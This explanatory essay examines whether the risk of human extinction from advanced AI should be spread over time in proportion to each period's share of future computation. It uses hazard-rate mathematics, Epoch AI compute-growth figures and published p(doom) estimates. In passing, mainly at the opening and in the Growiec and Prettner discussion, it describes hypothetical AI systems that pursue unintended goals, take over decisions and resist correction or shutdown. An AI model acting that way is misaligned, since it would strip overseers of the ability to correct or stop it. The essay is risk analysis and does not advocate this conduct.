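# Whether the risk of human extinction from advanced AI scales with the share of future computation

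## The question and what is needed to answer it

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, and others dismiss the idea. In the usual account, an AI system surpasses people at nearly everything, pursues goals its developers did not intend, and resists every attempt to stop it. People often state this risk as a single probability, nicknamed p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists estimates ranging from 0%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to almost 100%, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy.

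An estimate of total extinction risk is hard to use without dates. A government deciding whether to restrict AI this year, or a person deciding how much to save for old age, needs to know how much of the risk falls in the next ten years. Public estimates often don't specify this. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The same article gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, with no period attached. If Hinton's estimate covered a century, and the risk were the same in every year, only one or two percentage points would fall in the next ten years, and Hubinger's estimate for that decade would be at least five times Hinton's.

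The simplest way to spread a total risk of extinction over time is to assign the same risk to every year, and most people probably do this without noticing. Another proposal assigns risk in proportion to computation, the arithmetic operations that computers carry out. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Under this proposal, a decade with a hundred times as much computation as another is a hundred times as dangerous.

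### One total, two timetables

Suppose that someone puts the total risk of human extinction from advanced AI at 20% and, for simplicity, expects all of that risk and all the world's remaining computation to fall within the next thirty years. Computers do 1% of that computation in the first decade, 9% in the second and 90% in the third. These numbers are made up, but a split this uneven is plausible. It results if the running total of computation from today grows tenfold with each further decade.

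| Decade | Share of future computation | Risk if every year counts equally | Risk if every operation counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| Second | 9% | 6.7% | 1.8% |
| Third | 90% | 6.7% | 18% |

The risk in the first decade is 6.7% on one timetable and 0.2% on the other. Two people who held these timetables would both give 20% as their p(doom), but their estimates for that decade would differ by a factor of more than thirty.

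Twenty years without a catastrophe would also lower their estimates by different amounts. For the person who counts years, most of the risk would have passed, and the chance of extinction in the final decade, given survival so far, would be 6.7 out of the remaining 86.7, or about 8%. For the person who counts operations, it would be 18 out of 98, or about 18%, only slightly below the original 20%.

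### Extinction, existential catastrophe and loss of control

A total risk can be divided into shares only if it is the risk of a single event. This literature uses similar names for three different events.

Extinction means that no humans remain alive, while existential catastrophe is a broader term. Growiec and Prettner use the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". These include extinction and futures in which people survive in a drastically worse condition from which they can never recover. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the term in nearly the same way, to mean immediate extinction or a similarly complete and permanent loss of welfare.

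Loss of control is different from extinction. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan, who models how AI companies divide their computing capacity, defines the danger as "an absorbing loss of human control over AI". In mathematics, an absorbing state is one that can't be left once entered, so the definition covers any permanent loss of control, whether or not anyone dies.

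Human extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so its probability cannot exceed that of existential catastrophe from the same cause over the same period. The probability of loss of control could be higher or lower than either, because people might lose control of an AI that continues to treat them well, and a malicious group might use an obedient AI to kill everyone.

The size of the possible error shows up in Growiec and Prettner's own arithmetic. They break p(doom) into four probabilities. The first, p₁, is the chance that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. Next comes p₂, the chance that such AI takes over the decisions that matter, so that people can no longer interfere. Given a takeover, p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and p₄ the chance that goals which began well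 go wrong later and resist correction. Then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

In one illustrative scenario, arrival is certain, takeover has a probability of 80%, and p₃ and p₄ are both 10%. The chance of takeover is then 80% and the chance of doom 15%. In a more pessimistic scenario, arrival has a probability of 95% and both takeover and misalignment are certain, so the chances of takeover and doom are both 95%. The chance of doom therefore can't be worked out from the chance of takeover alone, because it also depends on what one believes about the goals of the system that has taken over.

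Even that 15% is not a probability of extinction, because the event in Growiec and Prettner's formula is extinction or permanent disempowerment. They say at the outset that p(doom) typically refers to human extinction within this century. They also restrict the analysis to takeovers and note that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the risk. Their figure from the forecasting site Metaculus is for another slightly different event, extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100. That chance is 5%, of which AI contributes about three percentage points.

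The choice of event affects the timing as well as the size of the risk. Growiec and Prettner allow extinction to come well after the takeover that leads to it. Suppose AI systems take control in the second decade of the example above and the last people die in the third. A forecaster who counts years gives both decades the same weight, so the choice of date matters little. It matters much more to a forecaster who counts operations, because the second decade has 9% of the computation and the third has 90%. If computation is dangerous because it leads to a loss of control, the date of that loss makes more sense to use, even when the total refers to extinction.

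### Hazard rate and cumulative hazard

Calculating a risk that builds up over a period takes slightly more than division. The standard tool is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of exposure that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H.

The step from H to a probability goes through survival. Cut the period into many thin slices, each with its own small hazard. The chance of getting through all of them is the product of the chances of getting through each one, and as the slices get thinner that product approaches e^(−H). The probability of catastrophe is whatever remains:

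P = 1 − e^(−H).

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard lasting a year, which makes H = 0.12 and the probability about 11%. The probability is below 12% because December's hazard matters only if nothing has gone wrong by the end of November. The gap between H and the probability is slight for small risks but widens as H grows. Gan's main scenario has a 75% probability of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Doubling that hazard would raise the probability to about 94% rather than double it. The 20% in the table corresponds to H = 0.223.

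Gan measures exposure in months, but the formula doesn't require a unit of time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate depend on the level of technology a civilisation has reached, and add up the hazard across levels of technology instead of across years. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there. The total is the same, since this is only a change of variable, but it is much easier to see what happens when a civilisation passes through a dangerous level quickly. Exposure can also be an event. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, looks for evidence about superhuman AI in the share of large animal species that died out shortly after humans arrived, where the arrival matters more than the number of years.

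The exposure measure is the quantity along which risk builds up. It could be years, operations, doublings of computation, or capability gained. Choosing a measure says little about the risk by itself, because any hazard curve over years can be redrawn as a curve over operations. Assuming that the hazard is constant along the chosen measure is a stronger claim. If every operation carries the same hazard, the hazard per year is that constant multiplied by the number of operations in the year, so it rises in proportion to computation.

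### The share rule

The proposal in its plainest form is the share rule. Let P be the total probability that AI ever causes human extinction, counting from now. Let Cᵢ be the computation done in period i, and C all the computation that will be done from now on. Then the probability of extinction in period i is

Pᵢ = P × Cᵢ / C.

These are probabilities as seen from today, so they add up to P over all periods. The rule offers no help with P itself, which has to come from somewhere else. It also needs a forecast of C, and C has no end date: computation in the twenty-third century counts, if there is any. (Spreading the cumulative hazard by share, instead of the probability, gives almost the same result at a total of 20%: the first decade gets 0.22% in place of 0.20%.)

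Someone who adopts this rule could mean either of two things by it.

One reading is causal: computing operations create danger, perhaps because each is a small part of training a stronger system or of running one that might misbehave. On this reading, there is a true hazard per operation, even if nobody knows its value, and a world that did less computation would be safer.

The other is a claim about where to start when ignorant. The forecaster has an estimate of the total risk, does not know when the danger will fall, and wants a reasonable way to divide the total over time before looking at detailed evidence. Statisticians call such a starting point a prior. A person can hold the share rule as a prior without believing that any computing operation has ever endangered anyone, and should give it up as soon as better evidence about timing appears.

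The two readings are easy to confuse because they give nearly the same table for a fixed forecast, but they give different results when the forecast changes. Suppose the person in the example learns that the third decade will see ten times as much computation as they had thought, with the first two decades unchanged. The first decade's share drops from 1% to about 0.11%. Someone who holds the rule as a prior, and whose total of 20% rests on other grounds, lowers the first decade's probability of extinction from 0.2% to 0.02%. Someone who holds the causal reading has no reason to change the first decade's probability, since its operations are as many and as dangerous as before. They instead raise the cumulative hazard from 0.223 to about 2.03, which raises the total probability of extinction from 20% to 87%.

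The same news makes the next ten years look safer on one reading and the whole future look far worse on the other. The share rule as written, with P held fixed, fits the prior reading. Anyone using it causally has to recalculate P whenever the forecast of computation changes, rather than keep it at 20%.

### What has appeared in print

No published paper seems to argue for the share rule. In online discussions, people have occasionally assumed, for the sake of a model, that AI risk is proportional to the available computing power, with an unknown coefficient. Others tend to object that a probability cannot keep growing exponentially because it cannot exceed one. This doesn't refute the assumption, since a hazard rate can grow without limit while the probability of extinction, 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, stays below one. But the people who made the assumption were exploring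 a model, not defending the assumption, and they were discussing the computing power that exists at a given time rather than a share of all future computation.

The prior reading resembles the approach in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report by Tom Davidson for Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. The report estimates how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) would seem to someone who knew little beyond how long researchers had been trying to build it. Davidson starts from Laplace's rule, which treats the past as a run of failed trials with an unknown chance of success and lowers the estimate of that chance after each failure. He finds severe problems with the simple version and replaces it with a more general family of rules. In his central case, the first trial, in 1956, has a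 1 in 300 chance of success, and after n failures the next trial has a chance of 1 in (300 + n). With one trial per calendar year, this gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

When he instead counts trials in researcher-years, or in computation used to develop AI, the estimate rises by a factor of two to four. These calculations differ only in what the forecaster chose to count. That is good evidence that the choice of exposure measure needs its own argument, and it shows that careful people have considered computation as a candidate.

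Davidson's method gives the share rule only limited support. It concerns the arrival of AGI, which may or may not be followed by extinction. Its unit also differs from the share rule's, since according to Epoch AI, a research institute, one trial in the computation version is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used so far. A doubling therefore contains about 70 trials whatever the starting amount, so a later doubling counts no more than an earlier one, although it takes far more operations. If computation grew at a steady exponential rate, these trials would arrive at a steady rate per year, and the risk would again be spread evenly over time. In the three-decade example, that means about 6.7% per decade, compared with 0.2%, 1.8% and 18% under the share rule.

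The causal reading has even less support. Growiec and Prettner model the extinction hazard as a function of calendar time, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner tie it to technology in general. Gan comes closest, with a model in which computation drives AI research and more capable systems are more dangerous. But computation affects the hazard only through capability, and with diminishing returns. At a given level of capability, quadrupling research computation only doubles the pace of progress, so an operation does not add a fixed amount of risk.

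## Measuring how computation is spread over time

To use the share rule, a forecaster needs to estimate the computation in each period and the total of all future computation. Good data on the recent growth of AI computing allow a reasonable guess at the next few years, but guesses at the total can differ by a factor of 10^30 or more. Before estimating either, the forecaster has to decide which operations count.

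### Which operations count

The broadest measure counts every operation on every computer. It requires no judgement about what is dangerous, but it gives an operation in a video game the same weight as one in AI training. Someone who holds the share rule as a prior might accept this for simplicity. It is harder to accept on the causal reading, because video games don't bring anyone closer to losing control of AI.

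A narrower measure counts only the operations on AI chips, for which much better data exist. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together provide most of the world's AI computing capacity. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI converts other chips to this unit by dividing their peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

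In practice, chips run below their peak speed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a model of AI chips to 111 test runs and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed. If that percentage is constant, it doesn't affect the share rule, because it applies to both the period's computation and the total and cancels out. It would distort the shares only if it changed over time.

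A more serious problem is that many uses of AI chips have little connection to the usual extinction scenarios. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its AI chips for recommender systems, which choose the advertisements and posts that people see.

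If the danger comes from creating stronger systems, it makes more sense to count training, the process that adjusts a model until it performs well. But training uses only part of AI developers' computation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 computation about evenly between research and development, which includes training, and running finished models for users. In 2024, most of the research and development share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Those experiments helped improve later models, so counting only final runs would miss part of the cause.

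If the danger comes from AI systems acting in the world, the forecaster should count the computation used to run models, known as inference. A rough proxy is the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Epoch AI found that the number processed by Google and by all providers together has been growing about tenfold a year, although it calls its estimates of demand highly uncertain. The world's capacity to run a model of fixed size has been growing only 3.4-fold a year. Providers can make up the difference by using spare capacity and switching to smaller models, but only for a while.

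According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026, capacity for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A measure based on agent activity would therefore put even less of the risk in the near future than one based on operations.

### How fast each measure is growing

Estimates of growth in AI chip capacity range from about 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold a year. They differ mostly because they count different things over different years. Using data from January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The total tripled in 2025. The lowest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated in November 2026), is for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which grows 2.5-fold a year, or doubles every nine months.

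Sales grew much faster in 2023, about sixfold, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. After such a surge, total capacity keeps growing faster than sales for a while, then settles at the same rate, which will be 2.5-fold a year if sales continue to grow that fast. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

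The computation used for training has grown faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives four- to fivefold growth a year for notable models since 2010. Epoch AI estimates fivefold growth a year for the most advanced language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval from fourfold to sixfold. The two estimates agree fairly well despite covering different periods.

One training run can't use more chips than the world has, so this gap can't last forever. Developers have also made their runs about 1.4 times as long each year, and Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, a limit that the most advanced systems should reach in about 2027. Longer training has provided roughly a third of the growth since 2018. Developers could make up for losing this growth by using more chips at once, and Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre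 has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Money is a broader constraint on growth in computation. Spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. Epoch AI argues that leading developers can outgrow the industry for a few more years by taking a larger share of its chips. After that, they could keep quadrupling their computation each year only if total spending more than doubled each year, which would require AI to speed up economic growth dramatically. The assumption that present growth rates will continue to 2030 is already strong, and it becomes much stronger if extended to 2050.

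All of these measures count physical computation. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by this gain in efficiency, so equal amounts yield roughly equal capability. It is a better measure if risk depends on what AI systems can do, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its main estimate by looking for models that match the capability of earlier ones with less training computation. The savings range from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold a year. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because there are so few examples.

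An earlier estimate, from 2024, was a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes this for small models. At a training scale of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the decade could be only 20-fold. That is less than the 32-fold gain hardware would make over the same time under Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years.

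The same paper finds that 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of computation came from a single change, the move from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which today's language models use. These findings make effective compute awkward to use. The gain depends on the size of the training run, so we can't multiply all of a year's operations by a single factor. The gain also seems to arrive in jumps, so a smooth growth rate can be badly wrong for any particular year.

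The choice of measure makes a large difference even over five years. The table below applies each growth rate from 2026 to 2030. The shares are illustrative calculations, not forecasts from the sources.

| What counts | Growth per year | Share falling in 2026 | Share falling in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | None | 20% | 20% |
| Operations on AI chips, low estimate | 2.5× | 1.6% | 61% |
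| Operations on AI chips, high estimate | 3.3× | 0.6% | 70% |
| Computation in leading training runs | 5× | 0.13% | 80% |
| Tokens processed | 10× | 0.009% | 90% |
| Effective compute in leading training runs, 2.7× from algorithms | 13.5× | 0.003% | 93% |
| Effective compute in leading training runs, 10× from algorithms | 50× | 0.00002% | 98% |

Most of the five-year total falls in 2030 on every measure of AI activity. The share that falls in 2026 varies far more, by a factor of about 100,000 between measures. The choice of measure therefore matters much more for estimating the risk this year than for estimating the risk in the last year of a period of fast growth.

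### What steady doubling does

When a quantity doubles at regular intervals, each interval adds about as much as all the earlier ones together. If computers do 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units of computation in five successive years, the last year's 16 units slightly exceed the 15 units of the previous four. If the growth is smooth and extends back indefinitely, exactly half of all computation to date took place in the last doubling time.

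If computation grows by a factor g each year, the most recent year accounts for 1 − 1/g of all computation so far. That is 60% if g is 2.5 and 70% if g is 3.3. Epoch AI therefore loses little by starting most of its chip records in 2023 or 2024. The last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's AI computing power even if no chip ever wore out.

If AI computation doubles every nine months, computers will do as much of it in the next nine months as in all of history. A forecaster who divides risk among periods in proportion to their share of computation will therefore always assign little to the past and the near future compared with later periods.

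If computation kept doubling forever, the total would be infinite and the share of any finite period would be zero. The share rule would then assign no risk to any such period, while still assigning 20% to the future as a whole. To get a useful answer, the forecaster has to specify when growth stops and what happens afterwards.

### A ceiling on growth

Suppose that the rate of computation doubles every year until it reaches some ceiling R, then stays at R for 100 years. However long the growth era lasted, all the computation in it adds up to R/ln 2, or about 1.44 years' worth at the final rate. The next century adds 100 years' worth. The growth era's share is therefore

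1.44 / (1.44 + 100) ≈ 1.4%.

The ceiling R appears in every term and cancels out, so the growth era's share is the same whether growth stops at a thousand times today's rate or a trillion times. The share depends only on the length of the plateau and the speed of the growth. A plateau of 1,000 years reduces it to about 0.14%. If the plateau lasts 100 years but the rate doubles every two years instead of every year, the share rises to 2.8%.

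In the three-decade example, the running total grew tenfold with each decade, the total risk was 20%, and all computation ended after thirty years. If computation instead plateaued, continuing for another century at the rate reached in the thirtieth year, the first three decades would contain the same amount of computation, but their share of the total would fall from 100% to about 4.2%. Their combined risk would fall from 20% to 0.8%, and the risk in the first decade from 0.2% to 0.008%.

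During a plateau, every year has the same share of computation, so counting operations is equivalent to counting years. A plateau could begin quite soon if the financial constraints do limit growth. Suppose AI computation grows 2.5-fold a year until 2035 and then stays level until 2100. Of the computation done in the rest of this century, about 1.7% would occur before 2035 and about 15% in each full decade afterwards. The share rule would then differ from counting years mainly by assigning almost no risk to the next nine years.

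### Physical limits and the size of the total

The ceiling on computation depends partly on physics, and *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) collects several calculations of the limits. In one of them, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that an "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer as fast as the laws of physics allow, would carry out about 10^51 operations a second. Ordinary computers at the time managed about 10^10. Lloyd estimated that Moore's law would take 250 years to close the gap, though he thought the trend was highly unlikely to continue that long.

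Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, also physicists, considered a whole civilisation instead of one kilogram of matter. They concluded that Moore's law could not continue for more than 600 years, even if the civilisation spread through space at the speed of light. Krauss later said that the limit for humanity was less than 400 years away, partly because some of the 600 years have already passed.

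Today's AI computing is tiny beside these limits. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's newest chips imply that the world's AI chips could together do roughly 10^23 low-precision operations a second at the end of 2025. Suppose that they averaged a million times that rate for the remaining 74 years of this century. They would do about 2 × 10^38 operations in total. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could do the same number in less than a trillionth of a second. (An operation in Lloyd's sense is not quite the same thing as one on an AI chip, but the difference hardly matters on this scale.)

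A forecaster could also assume that computation doubles every two years until it reaches the limit and then ends, with no plateau. If the limit were 250 years away, the rest of this century would contain about 3 × 10^−27 of all future computation. If it were 600 years away, the share would be about 7 × 10^−80. These calculations are also illustrative. A plateau would make the shares even smaller, and Vinding notes that civilisation could last more than a trillion years.

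Some estimates start from what the computation might be used for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that a technologically mature civilisation could support 10^54 subjective years of life for detailed computer simulations of human brains. Even if each simulated brain needed only one operation per subjective second, far fewer than is realistic, those lives would take about 3 × 10^61 operations. The 2 × 10^38 operations assumed above for this century would be less than 10^−22 of that.

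The physical limits are upper bounds on total computation, not forecasts of it. Vinding stresses that engineering and economics are likely to end growth well before physics does. Energy could also be a constraint. The physicist Tom Murphy calculated that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would require solar panels over all of the Earth's land in less than 350 years and the entire output of the sun within 1,350. Total computation could also be much smaller if people restrict it, lose interest in it, or never settle beyond the Earth.

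### Averaging over an unknown total

When a forecaster is unsure about the total, dividing this century's computation by the average total gives the wrong share, and the error can be enormous.

Suppose this century has one unit of computation, and the total is equally likely to be 10 units or a billion. The century's share is 10% in the first case and nearly zero in the second, so the average share is 5%. Dividing one unit by the average total, about 500 million units, instead gives 0.0000002%. The possibility of a billion units should at most halve the answer, from 10% to 5%, but here it determines almost the entire result.

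The same thing happens with a more realistic spread of possibilities. Call the total N, again counted so that this century's computation equals 1, and suppose that N could be anything from 10 to 10^30. Let the distribution be log-uniform, meaning that each factor of ten is equally likely: N is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 10^29 and 10^30. The century's share is 1/N, and its average is

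E(1/N) = (1/10 − 1/10^30) / ln(10^29) ≈ 0.15%.

The average total is

E(N) = (10^30 − 10) / ln(10^29) ≈ 1.5 × 10^28,

so dividing 1 by the average total gives about 7 × 10^−29. The correct share is more than 10^25 times as large. If the total risk is 20% and does not depend on N, the share rule assigns this century a risk of about 0.03%. That is small, but a government might still spend money to reduce it, whereas a risk of 10^−29 would be too small for anyone to care about.

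Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, makes this correction in a different debate. The philosopher William MacAskill had argued that people alive today are very unlikely to be among the most influential who will ever live, given how many people may come after them. Mogensen considers a version of the argument in which the number of future people is uncertain. Let N now be the number of people, in millions, who live from now on. If N were known to be n, a person with no other evidence should put the chance of being among the million most influential at 1/n. When N is uncertain, the chance is the average of these values, each weighted by its probability:

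Σ (1/n) Pr(N = n) = E(1/N).

This is the ordinary law of total probability, and it never produces 1/E(N). Mogensen credits William Kiely with raising similar points in an online discussion. To show how much this matters, Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the current generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. That assumption alone makes the chance at least thirteen orders of magnitude larger than the one in a million trillion suggested by MacAskill's figures.

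Vasco Grilo applied the same correction to centuries in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum on 10 August 2023, below a post about Mogensen's paper. Using the average of 1/N, Grilo estimated that the prior probability of this being the most important century is less than 0.987%. MacAskill's formulation, which uses the reciprocal of the average N, would have given less than 10^−18. The choice of average can therefore turn a probability of nearly 1% into one that is practically zero. Grilo's figure counts each century equally, however much computation it contains, so it does not estimate this century's share of computation.

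When the correct average is used, uncertainty about the smallest possible total matters much more than uncertainty about the largest. In the log-uniform example, about 90% of the average share comes from totals between 10 and 100, although the chance of a total in that range is only 3.4%. Raising the upper limit from 10^30 to 10^60 halves the average share, from 0.15% to 0.07%. If the total could be as small as 2 units, so that this century might have half of all future computation, the average share rises to 0.7%. If the total must be at least 1,000 units, it falls to about 0.002%.

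So a forecaster need not settle how much computation a galaxy could support. It is much more useful to know how likely computation is to stop or level off within the next few centuries because of war, regulation, or a lack of energy or demand. Computation could also stop because people die out, in which case the total depends on the extinction risk that the share rule is supposed to divide.

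## Turning computation into a probability for each period

Forecasting extinction from a forecast of computation also requires a rule for how risk builds up as computers do more operations. The share rule is one candidate. Three others are nearly as easy to state, and they can give very different results for the same total risk and computation forecast.

### Four rules and one example

The share rule multiplies the total probability P by period i's share of future computation, Cᵢ / C.

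The constant-hazard rule makes every operation equally dangerous. If each one carries a hazard h, period i has a cumulative hazard of hCᵢ. People can die out in that period only if they have survived until it begins, so

Pᵢ = e^(−hBᵢ) × (1 − e^(−hCᵢ)),

where Bᵢ is the computation between now and the start of the period. To reach a given total P, the forecaster sets h to −ln(1 − P) / C.

The doubling rule attaches the same hazard, k, to every doubling of all the computation ever done. If the all-time total grows from K₁ to K₂ during a period, the period's cumulative hazard is

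H = k × log₂(K₂ / K₁).

Davidson's report on AGI timelines counts computation in much the same way.

Computation plays a smaller part in the threshold rule, where it only decides when a dangerous capability arrives. Nobody knows how much computation the capability requires, so the forecaster spreads probability over the possible thresholds. If Aᵢ is the chance that the world crosses the threshold in period i, and q is the chance that the capability then leads to extinction,

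Pᵢ = q × Aᵢ.

If people survive the arrival, further computation adds no risk.

The three-decade example, whose numbers are all made up, can illustrate all four rules. As before, the total risk is 20%, and the decades contain 1%, 9% and 90% of future computation. The doubling rule also depends on past computation, so suppose that the first decade multiplies the all-time total by ten. For the threshold rule, suppose that q is 20% and that the capability is certain to arrive within the thirty years, with a 30% chance of arriving in the first decade, 50% in the second and 20% in the third.

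| Decade | Share rule | Constant-hazard rule | Doubling rule | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2% | 0.22% | 7.3% | 6% |
| Second | 1.8% | 1.98% | 6.5% | 10% |
| Third | 18% | 17.8% | 6.2% | 4% |

The share rule and the constant-hazard rule give almost the same probabilities. The doubling rule is nearly equivalent to counting years, because each decade contains slightly more than three doublings.

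The last column depends entirely on the forecaster's guess about the threshold. If every operation were equally likely to be the one that crosses it, the threshold rule would give the same numbers as the share rule. This is probably the best defence of the share rule as a prior, since some operation will cross the threshold and nobody knows which. But in this example, treating all operations alike means being 90% sure that the threshold lies within the last tenfold increase in computation, which is surprisingly confident. Someone who had no idea how much computation the capability needs would more naturally treat each tenfold increase as equally likely to contain the threshold. That gives about 6.7% per decade, close to the doubling rule.

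### Equal shares and equal hazards

The share rule and the constant-hazard rule agree only when the total risk is small. Suppose the total risk is 75%, or a cumulative hazard of ln 4, and computation is divided into two equal halves. The share rule gives each half a 37.5% risk. Under the constant-hazard rule, each half has a hazard of ln 2, so humanity has a 50% chance of surviving each half it reaches. The probability of extinction is therefore 50% in the first half and 25% in the second.

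Now suppose that the first half passes safely. Someone who holds the constant-hazard rule still puts the risk in the second half at 50%. Someone who holds the share rule puts it at 37.5 out of the remaining 62.5, or 60%. Under the share rule, then, operations become more dangerous as time goes on. If x is the fraction of future computation already done, the probability of having survived so far is 1 − Px, and the hazard per unit of x is

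P / (1 − Px).

If P is the total risk, the risk per unit of computation, given survival so far, rises from P at the start to P / (1 − P) at the end. With a total risk of 20%, the last operation is only 1.25 times as dangerous as the first, which is why the two columns in the table look alike. With a total risk of 75%, it is four times as dangerous, and with 99%, 100 times.

There is no obvious reason why an operation should become more dangerous because fewer remain, so anyone who believes that operations cause the danger should prefer the constant-hazard rule.

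### How fast the risk rises when computation doubles

If the hazard per unit of computation is constant, and computation has doubled every year for a long time and continues to do so, the cumulative hazard H also doubles every year. A cumulative risk of 10% corresponds to H = 0.105, 50% to H = 0.693, and 99% to H = 4.61. Each step is about a 6.6-fold increase in H, or 2.7 doublings, so the risk climbs from 10% to 50% in about 2.7 years and from 50% to 99% in about 2.7 more.

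One of the forum contributors who modelled AI risk as proportional to computing power pointed out that once the cumulative risk reaches 50%, it reaches 99% very soon after. Forecasts of 10% by 2040 and 90% by 2040 would both put extinction in the 2040s.

At the growth rates that Epoch AI has measured for AI chips, each of the two steps would be even shorter, at about 2.1 years if computation grows 2.5-fold a year and 1.6 years if it grows 3.3-fold. If computation instead doubled every year until the cumulative risk reached 10% and then stayed level, the risk would rise much more slowly. It would reach 50% about eight years after the growth stopped and 99% about 62 years after it stopped.

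These numbers make it important to get the date of a forecast right. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) fairly objects that figures such as Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade have no data behind them. But the article also quotes "within the next decade" and then restates the claim as a chance of destruction by 2030. If the hazard per unit of computation is constant and computation grows 2.5-fold a year, a 10% risk by September 2036 implies a risk of only about 0.06% by the end of 2030, while a 10% risk by the end of 2030 implies near-certain extinction by about 2035.

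### Moderate risk now or lasting survival

Assuming a constant hazard, where every operation is equally dangerous, creates a worse problem over the long run. Many people believe that the risk of extinction this century is about 10% and that humanity has a fair chance of surviving for a very long time. They can't hold both beliefs under this assumption if the future contains much more computation than this century does.

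Suppose this century contains 10^−10 of all future computation, a much larger share than some of the physical limits would give. A 10% risk of extinction this century corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.105. If later operations are as dangerous as this century's, the cumulative hazard for the whole future is ten billion times as large, or about 10^9. The probability of surviving all of it is about e^(−10^9), a decimal with more than 400 million zeros before the first nonzero digit.

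Conversely, if the total risk is 50%, the cumulative hazard for the whole future is 0.693, and this century's portion is 0.693 × 10^−10. The risk this century is then about 7 × 10^−11, which is too low to worry about.

Switching to the share rule doesn't help. Under it, this century's risk can't exceed this century's share of computation, even if extinction is eventually certain. With a share of 10^−10, a 10% risk this century would require the total probability of extinction to be a billion.

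More generally, if a period has a share f of future computation and a risk p, constant hazard makes the probability of lasting survival

(1 − p)^(1/f).

A 10% extinction risk this century would leave a 50% chance of lasting survival only if about 15% of all future computation took place this century.

The dilemma arises even if computers never fill a galaxy. In the earlier example where growth in AI computation stops in 2035, only about 1.7% of the century's remaining computation comes before then. If the risk before 2035 were 10% and the hazard per operation stayed the same, humanity's chance of surviving until 2100 would be about 0.2%.

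Being unsure about the total doesn't help much either. In the log-uniform example, where the total could be anything from 10 to 10^30 times this century's computation, a 10% risk this century leaves an average chance of lasting survival of about 0.3%. Nearly all of that chance comes from cases where the total is less than a hundred times this century's computation.

A forecaster has to assume that the hazard per operation will fall, unless they accept that the risk now is tiny, that long-term survival is hopeless, or that most of the computation will never happen. Philosophers call one version of this idea the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now and will drop to a very low level if humanity gets through a limited period.

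The decision to build dangerous AI can depend on whether a person believes the risk of extinction would recur or end after one success. A comment in *How reasonable is taking extinction risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers an AI company that keeps working although it puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more. If success only led to another such gamble, the company would be one step closer to eventual doom. The comment argues that success instead promises a stable situation with robust safety and no more draws from the "extinction urn". Whether success would bring that stability is a separate question, but if it would not, the company's gamble makes little sense for anyone who cares about the long run.

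Under the doubling rule, the hazard per operation falls in inverse proportion to cumulative computation. If this century accounts for 10^−10 of future computation, the rest of the future contains about 33 further doublings. If computation doubles ten times this century and the risk this century is 10%, the later doublings add a hazard of about 0.35, and the chance of lasting survival is about 63%. If it doubles 33 times this century with the same 10% risk, the later doublings add about as much hazard as this century's, and the chance is 81%. Extinction is certain under the doubling rule only if doublings continue without end, which is physically impossible.

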